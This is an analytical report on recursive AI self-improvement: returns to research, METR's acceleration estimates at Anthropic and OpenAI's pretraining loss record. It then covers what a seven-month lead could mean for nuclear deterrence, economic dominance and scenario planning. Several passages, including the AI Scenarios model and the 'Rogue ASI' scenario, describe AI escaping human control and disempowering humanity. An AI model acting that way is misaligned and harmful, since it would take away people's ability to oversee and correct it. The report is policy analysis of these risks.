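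AI does less of the work of deciding what to try. OpenAI reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR had found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. OpenAI hopes that by March 2028 it will have an AI researcher that can advance the field, according to The Indian Express.

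### A test for whether the loop accelerates

Software efficiency is the amount of AI capability a laboratory gets from a fixed amount of compute. If it doubles, the same chips can do twice as much work. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. To double efficiency once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the previous doubling also lets the chips do research twice as fast, so the time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is

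2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| r | First four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6, 17, 48, 136 | about 9,000 years |
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | 27 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
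| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times as efficient. That would take either decades or less than two years, depending on a modest difference in r.

The formula can't hold forever. With r at 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 20.5 months. Software must have some maximum efficiency, so r would have to fall as laboratories approached it. Analysts can therefore use the formula to determine whether an acceleration would start, but not how far it would go.

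The common argument that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't rule out an explosion, because the formula already allows for it. Even with r at 2, each doubling takes 41 percent more research than the last, but the loop accelerates because the researchers' speed grows by 100 percent.

A planner also shouldn't treat an r below 1 as reassurance. AI that took over all the research might immediately work much faster than the people it replaced. Suppose it cut the first doubling from six months to one. With r at 0.7, the next four doublings would take 1.3, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.3 months. Progress would slow throughout, but the laboratory would still get five doublings in about ten months, compared with two and a half years at the old pace.

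### Estimates of r

An analyst calculates r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative research effort. If efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year while cumulative effort doubles once, r is 1.5. But effort is hard to measure. If the analyst counts experiments as well as researchers, and therefore concludes that cumulative effort doubles twice a year, r falls to 0.75 and the forecast changes from an explosion to a slowdown.

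Epoch AI looked for cases with better records. In *Do the returns to software R&D point towards a singularity?* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and Ho used the chess program Stockfish, whose volunteers log the tests they run on each proposed change. They estimated r at about 0.8, but the estimate is uncertain enough that r could be above 1. Chess programs have a clear score and a long history, but they may be a poor guide to language models.

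Forethought, a British research institute, published the most cited estimate in this debate. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. These figures depend heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden started from historical data on AI software, then adjusted for factors the data leave out, including a possible shortage of compute for research. Their range for r covers both the 9,000-year row of the table and results faster than its last row.

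The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that they found that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last. They also fitted an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

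Laboratories hired more researchers and bought more chips in the same years, so for all of these estimates it is hard to tell which of the two produced the progress. If much of it came from the chips, the estimates overstate what researchers contributed, and AI researchers on a fixed number of chips would achieve less than r suggests. The estimates are also based on human researchers, and thousands of copies of one AI model might duplicate each other's work more than people do. I would treat 1.2 as a sign that the true value is close to the threshold, and put little weight on which side of it the estimate falls.

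### What slows the loop down

AI researchers need chips to run experiments, but the simple test assumes that research needs only researchers. Most people who doubt the explosion start from this point. Kwa guessed that Anthropic's researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for its research overall to go twice as fast, because compute for experiments wouldn't grow to match.

That guess can be put into the formula. If research speed grows as researcher productivity to the power a, then 3.5^a = 2 and a is about 0.55. Each doubling of efficiency would then speed up research by 2^0.55, or about 1.46 times, instead of 2. The ratio between one doubling time and the next becomes

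2^(1/r − 0.55)

and r has to be above 1.8 for progress to accelerate. With Forethought's median of 1.2, the doublings would take 6, 7.3, 8.9 and 10.8 months, so a mild explosion becomes a slowdown. This version is probably too pessimistic, because better software also makes many experiments cheaper. If a laboratory can train a test model with half the compute, it can run twice as many tests. The true threshold is likely to be somewhere between 1 and 1.8, and most of the published range for r leaves the matter open.

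Direct attempts to measure the compute bottleneck have been inconclusive. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their first model implied that researchers could substitute for compute, which would allow an intelligence explosion. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the same data implied that progress needs more of both, which would make an explosion much harder.

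Tasks that still need people impose a different limit. If AI does a share f of the work k times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − f + f/k)

Suppose AI does 90 percent of the work 100 times as fast. Research then goes about nine times as fast, because people take as long as before over the remaining tenth. If AI did half the work instantly, research would only double in speed. This is how AI can write most of a laboratory's code without greatly speeding up its research. The last few tasks to be automated add the most speed. If AI did 99 percent of the work 100 times as fast, research would go about 50 times as fast.

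Training runs also take time, with the largest lasting three to four months by outside estimates. If a new generation of models takes a year, including three months of training, then making everything else instantaneous would only quadruple the pace. Laboratories can partly avoid this limit by improving a model after its main training run or by shortening the run with more efficient software.

Chip factories are the slowest part of the loop. A better AI could help design a better chip within months, but building a factory takes years, and the factory needs machines from suppliers with long backlogs. A software-only explosion would have to happen on chips that already exist or are on order. If r turns out to be too low for that, self-improvement could still speed up over a decade or more as AI helps produce more chips. That would be far too slow to count as fast, though it would matter a great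 deal to a plan that runs to 2045.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment is the best outside evidence on how much AI is already speeding up AI research. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

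The estimate depends heavily on which models and tests are compared. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Unreleased models also affect the result. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published earlier because METR had data on newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. An analyst without access to company data would therefore have struggled to detect the acceleration.

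METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI help now accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. If so, AI help alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times what it was before.

Employees think AI helps them far more than that. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, they estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. By the formula based on Kwa's guess, that would make research about four times as fast, twice what METR measured. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered without much thought and a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually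 made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned a lower estimate, a fourfold productivity gain. Taken literally, that gain means AI helps as much as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast, which Redwood thought very unlikely.

The index could mislead in either direction. It covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. The index also has no natural unit. If the step from 150 to 160 is easier than the one from 130 to 140, steady progress will look like acceleration. On the other hand, METR may have underestimated the acceleration if AI is now taking over more of the research.

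METR also looked for the bottlenecks described above. It found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is probably the most important finding for a planner, but also one of the least secure. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and the public can't check the analysis because Anthropic redacted it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

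### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. Developers first train a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. This is pretraining. They then test the model on text it has not seen. If p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, its loss is

loss = −average of ln p

A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives losses on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models. A model with a loss of 0.99 gives the right token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 37 percent, and one with a loss of 0.76 gives it about 47 percent. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, though this probability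 is only about 10 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5's.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for OpenAI's released models and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. A laboratory starting at 0.76 would reach that range in five or six months at the new rate, or about three years at the old one.

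Pachocki attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation, so it does not mean that AI made OpenAI's research seven times as fast. A pseudonymous forum user, gw (2026), gives a similar explanation in *gw's Shortform*, saying that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated human research at once. A forum comment is weak evidence, but it fits what OpenAI says. If this explanation is right, the steep fall is partly catching up and may not continue.

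The measurement has its own problems. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it. Companies can be compared if they use the same test. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's data, close to that of one of OpenAI's 2026 models.

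Loss also misses much of what makes models useful. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. From GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.2 in late 2025, loss hardly moved while OpenAI's models became far more capable. A chart of loss therefore understates progress in those years and makes 2026 look more like a sudden change. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raises the same limitation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, although he also published his company's loss curve.

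Anthropic's and OpenAI's records both show faster progress in 2026, but they support each other less than they seem to. METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, while OpenAI thinks AI caused only a smaller part of its own speedup.

### Why forecasters disagree about timing

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel publicly revised his AI forecasts on 13 November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thinks that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

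Besides METR's finding, Patel's other reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in the autumn of 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel thinks AI research is similar because it also has many fairly simple discoveries that someone persistent enough could find. Pachocki makes the same comparison and thinks a comparable "avalanche" in pretraining could conceivably come in 2027.

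The comparison works well for finding ideas in AI research but less well for testing them. A computer can check a proof with little computation, but a new training method may work on a small model and fail on a large one, and finding out can take weeks on thousands of chips. Pachocki accepts that AI research depends more on experiments, but replies that researchers have often missed simple insights for years. An AI that found such insights could bring a burst of progress. Whether the burst continued would depend on r, which reflects how many such insights remain.

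Ramez Naam, a technology writer, objects that the evidence comes from the wrong tasks. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Real research tasks are messier than test questions, and AI can handle only much shorter ones. From June to October 2026, the length of real task that OpenAI's AI could complete four times out of five grew far more slowly than popular forecasts predicted. Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of accelerating progress, but the November evidence has superseded that claim. His point about messy tasks still stands, and METR partly shares it.

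Patel concedes part of this in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), where he repeats his long-held view that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive in ordinary jobs as a result. His forecast depends on AI becoming good at AI research before it becomes good at everything else.

Ege Erdil, one of the three researchers who estimated r from chess programs, sees about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). His median date for full automation is 2040. In the same debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave the explosion more than a 50 percent chance and expected superintelligence in 2027.

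Erdil had given his reasons in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), written for Epoch AI. He argued that AI has advanced largely because compute has grown, so a surge of AI researchers using the same chips would soon lack the compute to run enough experiments. He also thought that automating the whole economy would require many abilities that AI lacks, some of which look easy only because people find them easy. But he expects AI to keep advancing, and predicts that by the end of 2027 it will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots will fold laundry at about human speed.

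Erdil gives a one in five chance to an explosion within about two years, though a planner could easily misread his median as meaning that nothing dramatic will happen before 2040. Both debaters agreed that civilisation needs a plan for such an explosion, but their estimates of its likelihood differ by a factor of two or three.

### What observers have seen and what they are projecting

Observers have seen AI help people do AI research faster, but they have not seen a loop that keeps accelerating without more chips or more people. Patel projects such a loop from current trends and what happened in mathematics.

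A doubling in the pace of progress can be followed by either further acceleration or a slowdown. Suppose AI help has just cut the time for an efficiency doubling from six months to three, and that AI then takes over the research on fixed compute. If r is 2, the next two doublings take 2.1 and 1.5 months. If r is 0.7, they take 4.0 and 5.4 months. In the second case progress is already slowing, but both doublings are still faster than the old six months, so for about a year an observer who compared progress only with the old pace would report an acceleration.

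The second doubling takes 1.9 times as long in one case as in the other. The top of METR's confidence interval is also 1.9 times the bottom, so a measurement as uncertain as METR's could barely distinguish the two cases at that point. The third doubling takes 5.4 months in one case and 1.5 in the other, a difference that even a rough measurement should detect. But if r is 2, the third doubling would end less than seven months after the first began, leaving a government little time to act on the result.

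## Working out what fast self-improvement would do to the balance of power

If AI research sped itself up, planners could learn much less from a state's lag than they can now. Recent estimates put China roughly seven months behind the United States. That gap could be modest or hopeless, depending on how far the leader advances in that time.

### What a seven-month lead is worth

Suppose two states follow the same path of improvement, seven months apart. If capability, meaning software efficiency here, doubles every six months, the leader will be about 2.2 times (2^(7/6)) as capable as the follower for as long as the race lasts.

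Now let the doublings start at six months and get shorter, as they do when r, the measure of returns to AI research, is 2. After t months, once the follower has started too, the leader is ahead by a factor of

((27.5 − t)/(20.5 − t))²

The formula breaks down as t nears 20.5 months. The table compares this case with steady doublings (r = 1) and slowing ones (r = 0.7).

| r | Leader's advantage at month 7, when the follower starts | At month 13 | Just before month 18 |
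|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 2.2 times | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 2 | 2.3 times | 3.7 times | 14 times |

In the bottom row, the leader completes its sixth doubling just before month 18. The follower is still seven months behind, so a planner who tracked only the lag would see no change, even though the leader's advantage grew sixfold in less than a year.

The calculation assumes that the follower copies nothing from the leader, that neither state sabotages the other, and that software can keep improving without limit. It also assumes that both states have the same chips, which overstates China's progress, since China has fewer chips and would improve its AI more slowly.

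A ceiling on software efficiency would make the lead temporary. If efficiency could rise only 64-fold, the leader would hit the limit around month 18 and the follower would reach it seven months later. The leader would be at least ten times ahead for only about two months. With a ceiling of about 1,000-fold, its advantage would peak at about 140-fold and stay above tenfold for eight months. A leader that wants lasting power has to use its AI to secure it while still ahead.

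### The case for a single winner

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case early in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists that could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He illustrates such a lead with the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition was no larger than the Iraqi army, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours, and 292 of its troops died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that in a rapid intelligence explosion a few months might be enough.

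His own figures support the claim about a lead of years better than the claim about a lead of months. If a century of progress takes ten years, each calendar year brings ten years of technology. A lead of two or three years then produces a gap of 20 to 30 years, like the one in the Gulf War, but a lead of seven months produces a gap of only about six years. To open that 20-to-30-year gap in seven months, military technology would have to advance 34 to 51 times as fast as it used to. The case for months therefore depends on a different claim, that a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from far superhuman AI, which could shut down an army by hacking it. The Gulf War is also an imperfect comparison, because the coalition had already built its weapons and trained with them, and Iraq had no nuclear bomb.

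*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (AI Scenarios, 2025), by Amadori and colleagues, works out how states would behave if the argument were right. It assumes that governments fail to agree on any way of preventing dangerous AI, and that AI takes over the main bottlenecks in AI research. From then on, the single factor driving every strategically important capability is how good a state's strongest AI is at AI research.

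Under these assumptions, the superpowers race to superintelligence. A superpower that can see it is losing will attack. Whether it can see this depends on how predictable AI progress is and how well the leader hides its work. The race ends with one superpower permanently dominant, with a war between major powers, or with AI that escapes human control and destroys or permanently disempowers humanity.

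Middle powers have few good options in this model. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold chips or the machines that make them, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. Middle powers with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but AI Scenarios considers such threats unreliable because the red line would be vague and the only punishment would be catastrophic. That leaves what the model calls the Vassal's Wager, in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower. The wager succeeds only if that superpower wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a war, and then respects its ally's sovereignty even though nothing would force it to. Even if each of these conditions had an 80 percent chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the wager would succeed only 41 percent of the time.

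In the model, the leader keeps pulling away, as in the bottom row of the table, but in the other two rows a fixed lag gives no growing advantage. AI Scenarios offers no detailed forecast for what happens if progress stalls before AI can automate its own research, but it warns that weaker AI could still undermine nuclear deterrence, and that middle powers could lose diplomatic leverage if foreign companies automated much of their economies.

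### Hacking and weapons research

A state with better AI still has to turn it into power over other states, and hacking is the quickest way because it needs no new factories. But rivals can keep their most important systems offline. Goldstein and Salib make this point in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) about nuclear weapons, which aren't networked and can work with 1950s technology, although the systems that carry launch orders might be vulnerable. An attacker would also have to exploit the damage before the victim repaired it.

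Weapons research could change more, but over a longer time. In *AI and International Security*, written at OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the earlier pace. Navies can't replace submarines that quickly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the US Navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century.

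Nobody knows whether AI will speed up science that much. Pruet and colleagues find very few measurements of its effect and no sound way to extrapolate from them. A state must also turn a discovery into a weapon. If that takes both states three years, the leader still fields the weapon only seven months earlier, and its rival has three years to notice.

### Finding and destroying nuclear forces

To gain a decisive strategic advantage over Russia or China, the leading AI power would have to neutralize their nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment argued in an 80,000 Hours interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AI can't confer total dominance while rivals keep a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. The leading power could take that ability away by destroying the weapons first, cutting the networks that carry launch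 orders, or shooting down the missiles that survive.

The chance of success has to be very high before such an attack makes sense. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a first strike pays only if the gain from it exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D)/π

Here π is the chance of destroying the whole enemy arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of the attack itself. Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. With a 50 percent chance of success, the gain from attacking would have to exceed 102. At 90 percent the threshold falls to about 12, and at 99 percent to about 2. Better sensors could therefore weaken deterrence quickly when the chance of success is already high. But a government that put D at 10,000, because it couldn't bear to lose even a few cities, would still need a gain of about 102 at 99 percent.

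The same paper argues that a race to AGI has no such restraint, because the loser would have no second strike. That assumes AGI would give its owner complete domination, including over the loser's nuclear arsenal, and this assumption is the point in dispute.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most concrete case that AI could disarm a nuclear power. An attacker would have to find and sink every missile submarine, find the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, stop the victim from launching on warning, and intercept any remaining missiles. Pimpale argues that the obstacle has been cost rather than physics. Large fleets of radar satellites could look for submarines' wakes and for launchers on land. Satellites with lasers could find submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them.

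Pimpale forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the leader. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the side building missiles wins. If the interceptor's price fell to $100,000, the side building interceptors would win. But that would take a hundredfold drop. A tenfold drop would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile.

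Even a tenfold fall in costs looks difficult. Pimpale uses the accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration another 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would still be between a third and a half of today's level. Pimpale expects further savings on components, manufacturing engineers and the heavy paperwork of defence contracts, which is plausible but harder to check.

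The defender could respond by building more launchers, though if it is poorer than its rival, it may lose that contest too. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a frightened government might let more people order a launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. Either measure could preserve deterrence but would make accidental nuclear war much more likely. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons protect a country only temporarily, because one without comparable AI can't strengthen its arsenal fast enough. Arsenals that are still safe in 2035 could be vulnerable by 2045.

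Fear of being disarmed could do harm long before any state can disarm a rival. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports the conclusion of RAND's 2017 workshops on AI and nuclear risk: even a modest improvement in a rival's ability to track its missiles might make a state feel insecure enough to add weapons or consider striking first.

A state far ahead in AI could gain a great deal without disabling its rivals' nuclear weapons. As Goldstein and Salib point out, American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine. The leading state might win proxy wars and push rivals out of disputed regions, such as the South China Sea, while those rivals remained safe from invasion at home.

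### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country could become dominant through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a leading country could keep pulling away until it produced more than 99 percent of world output.

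Under ordinary growth it couldn't, because countries growing at the same rate keep the same shares. But if AI and robots can do all the work, output can pay for more of them, which produce more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Davidson describes this with

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is starting output and k sets the strength of the feedback. Suppose one trading bloc has 60 percent of world output and starts out growing at 6 percent a year, while the other has 40 percent and starts at 4 percent. The larger bloc's share rises to 69 percent after ten years, 86 percent after fifteen and 93 percent after sixteen.

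The United States has only about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. To outgrow them instead, it would first need more than half. Davidson thinks AI could raise its share to about 70 percent, by analogy with Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution. Davidson also notes that the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

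The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that technology spreads. American AI would earn the most by working with factories, machines and workers that are mostly abroad. If it taught a German factory to make better robots, the robots would be in Germany, and so would the next generation they built. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that shuts out authoritarian countries. He also considers seizing resources in space, which would more easily lock in an existing lead than create one.

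In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated two economies 4,000 times with widely varying assumptions. The leader started with an advantage lasting 3 to 24 months. The gap eventually closed in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96 percent of those runs included something like an intelligence explosion.

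These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the input ranges Sytsma chose. One parameter sets whether a technological lead tends to shrink as rivals copy it or grow as AI improves itself. Sytsma drew its values evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so progress was self-reinforcing in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. Roughly 78 percent of those runs reached the hundredfold gap, compared with 5 percent of the others. The length of the head start mattered less. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of runs that reached the hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 percent.

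Even with an intelligence explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to open. But followers had to act early. Once the leader was five times richer, Sytsma's toughest package of restrictions on its technology and hardware prevented only 12 percent of the cases driven by an intelligence explosion and delayed the rest by about a year. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it.

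### What could stop a leader

Theft is most valuable when progress is fastest. In the r = 2 case, stealing the leader's software would have given the follower a 2.3-fold gain at month 7 and a 14-fold gain just before month 18. Faster imitation also helps. If the follower kept its lag to two months, the leader would be only about 3 times ahead at that point. If the follower lost access to the leader's models and its lag grew to 13 months, the leader would be about 37 times ahead.

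Aschenbrenner expected China to steal the key algorithms, or even the automated researcher itself, unless American laboratories tightened their security. He recognises that this weakens his case for a lasting lead. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks will stop once AI does the research, because no human will know the secrets and no human spy can join a workforce of AI systems. That may be right about people, but someone could still steal the AI. A thief with few chips could run fewer copies, though, so theft wouldn't close the whole gap.

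The time it takes to build factories and power supplies also slows the leader down. Sytsma cites building times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. These delays help a follower that has time to copy the leader, but they hurt one that starts with fewer chips, because it can't quickly build more.

A rival that is falling behind might attack while it still can. Pruet and colleagues argue that it has little reason to do so if AI's benefits arrive gradually, and much more if they arrive abruptly. It would also have to notice the leader's progress in time. Delaney expects the early stages of an intelligence explosion to be slow enough for China to detect, but adds that China could be surprised if its decision-makers doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence. In 1949 American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic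 test, but Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that the first superintelligence will leave any such evidence. In the r = 2 case the leader's advantage is still under four at month 13, so a government that waited for clear proof would have only a few months left to act.

The leader may also lose control of its own systems, and the time it spends trying to prevent this shortens its lead. Aschenbrenner suggests that a leader might have to pause for six months during the intelligence explosion to make its AI safe, which would reduce a seven-month lead to one month. If it did not pause and lost control, it might not dominate anyone. Rendall and colleagues write that a decisive advantage could replace anarchy among states with hierarchy, but the state that built the AI would not necessarily be at the top.

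### One power, two or many

Self-improvement favours one power if it keeps accelerating through many doublings, rivals can't copy it, and the leader turns its advantage into weapons or output before they catch up. The leader could impose its will on nuclear-armed rivals only if their arsenals also became vulnerable. Otherwise, the likelier result is one very rich power that others still can't safely invade.

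A world with two leading AI powers is more likely if China stays close behind the leader and has enough chips to use what it copies, or if software progress reaches a low ceiling and the leader has only a few months to use its advantage. Secure arsenals would give both sides time. Many powers could compete if returns to AI research fall below the level needed for acceleration and good models keep getting cheaper, although middle powers would still need access to chips.

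Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a reprint of a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, sorts possible futures by whether AI reaches superintelligence and by how easily followers catch up. The ease of catching up seems to matter more for the number of powers. Even with r at 2, a follower two months behind stays within a factor of about three of the leader until month 18. Davidson is least certain about the spread of technology.

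The evidence on copying so far makes a single winner look less likely, since Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones, partly through distillation (training their models on the outputs of American models). But American companies were selling access to their models during this time, and a government that expected an intelligence explosion might well make them stop.

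## Building scenarios and war games

Nobody yet knows how easily followers will keep up with a leading AI power, so planners need several scenarios. Some also run war games, in which people must decide what to do in a given scenario.

### From thirty combinations to five

The Ottawa workshop of 26 March 2025 is a good example because its organisers published their method. They sent a background paper containing the scenarios to about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, who then spent a day discussing what each scenario would mean for national security.

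Cass-Beggs and da Mota built the scenarios from three uncertainties about the year 2030. AI could stall near today's level, plateau below AGI, keep advancing fast but still fall short of AGI, reach AGI, or reach superintelligence. People might or might not be able to control the most advanced systems. And the frontier could have many developers, two, or one that nobody can catch. A developer here can be a company or a state, so this isn't quite a count of powers. Five levels of capability, two of control and three numbers of developers give 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which the organisers chose five scenarios:

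| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Under control? | Leading developers | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026 | Yes | Many | Criminals and terrorists misuse AI |
| Precarious Precipice | Below AGI, perhaps one breakthrough away | Mostly | Many | People gradually lose their role in decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Superintelligence | Yes | Two or more | War between the owners |
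| Hyperpower | Superintelligence | Yes | One | Lasting tyranny |
| Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence) | Superintelligence | No | One or more | Human extinction |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota preferred extreme futures, since these are harder to handle and governments tend to neglect them. They treated the plateau and fast levels as one, because nobody living through a plateau could be sure it would last. This cut the grid from 30 combinations to 24, and skipping the AGI level cut it to 18. Below AGI they kept only the controllable versions, partly because weaker AI should be easier to control and partly because people adopt reliable AI more widely, which increases the risk of misuse. That left 12. They used a single scenario for one or more rogue superintelligences, since they saw little difference between these cases, and another for two or more controllable ones, which left nine.

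The organisers state no rule for cutting the nine possible futures to five. In all four of the missing futures, AI stays below AGI but the number of leading developers differs from that in the scenario they kept. The five scenarios therefore vary the number of developers only where superintelligence exists, so a planner can't use them to compare a 2030 in which one country leads in fast-improving but ordinary AI with a 2030 in which two countries are level. Yet the world of December 2026 is much closer to those two futures than to Hyperpower. A ministry that cares about the number of leading developers could use the grid to write the missing four scenarios itself.

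### What skipping AGI hides

The organisers left out AGI because they expect it to be a brief stage. Once one human-level AI exists, its owner can run many copies day and night at high speed, and the organisers think superintelligence would follow almost at once. But extra copies are only a bigger workforce, and nobody knows whether that would be enough to set off an intelligence explosion. By leaving out AGI, the organisers therefore assume an answer to one of the questions the scenarios should help planners explore.

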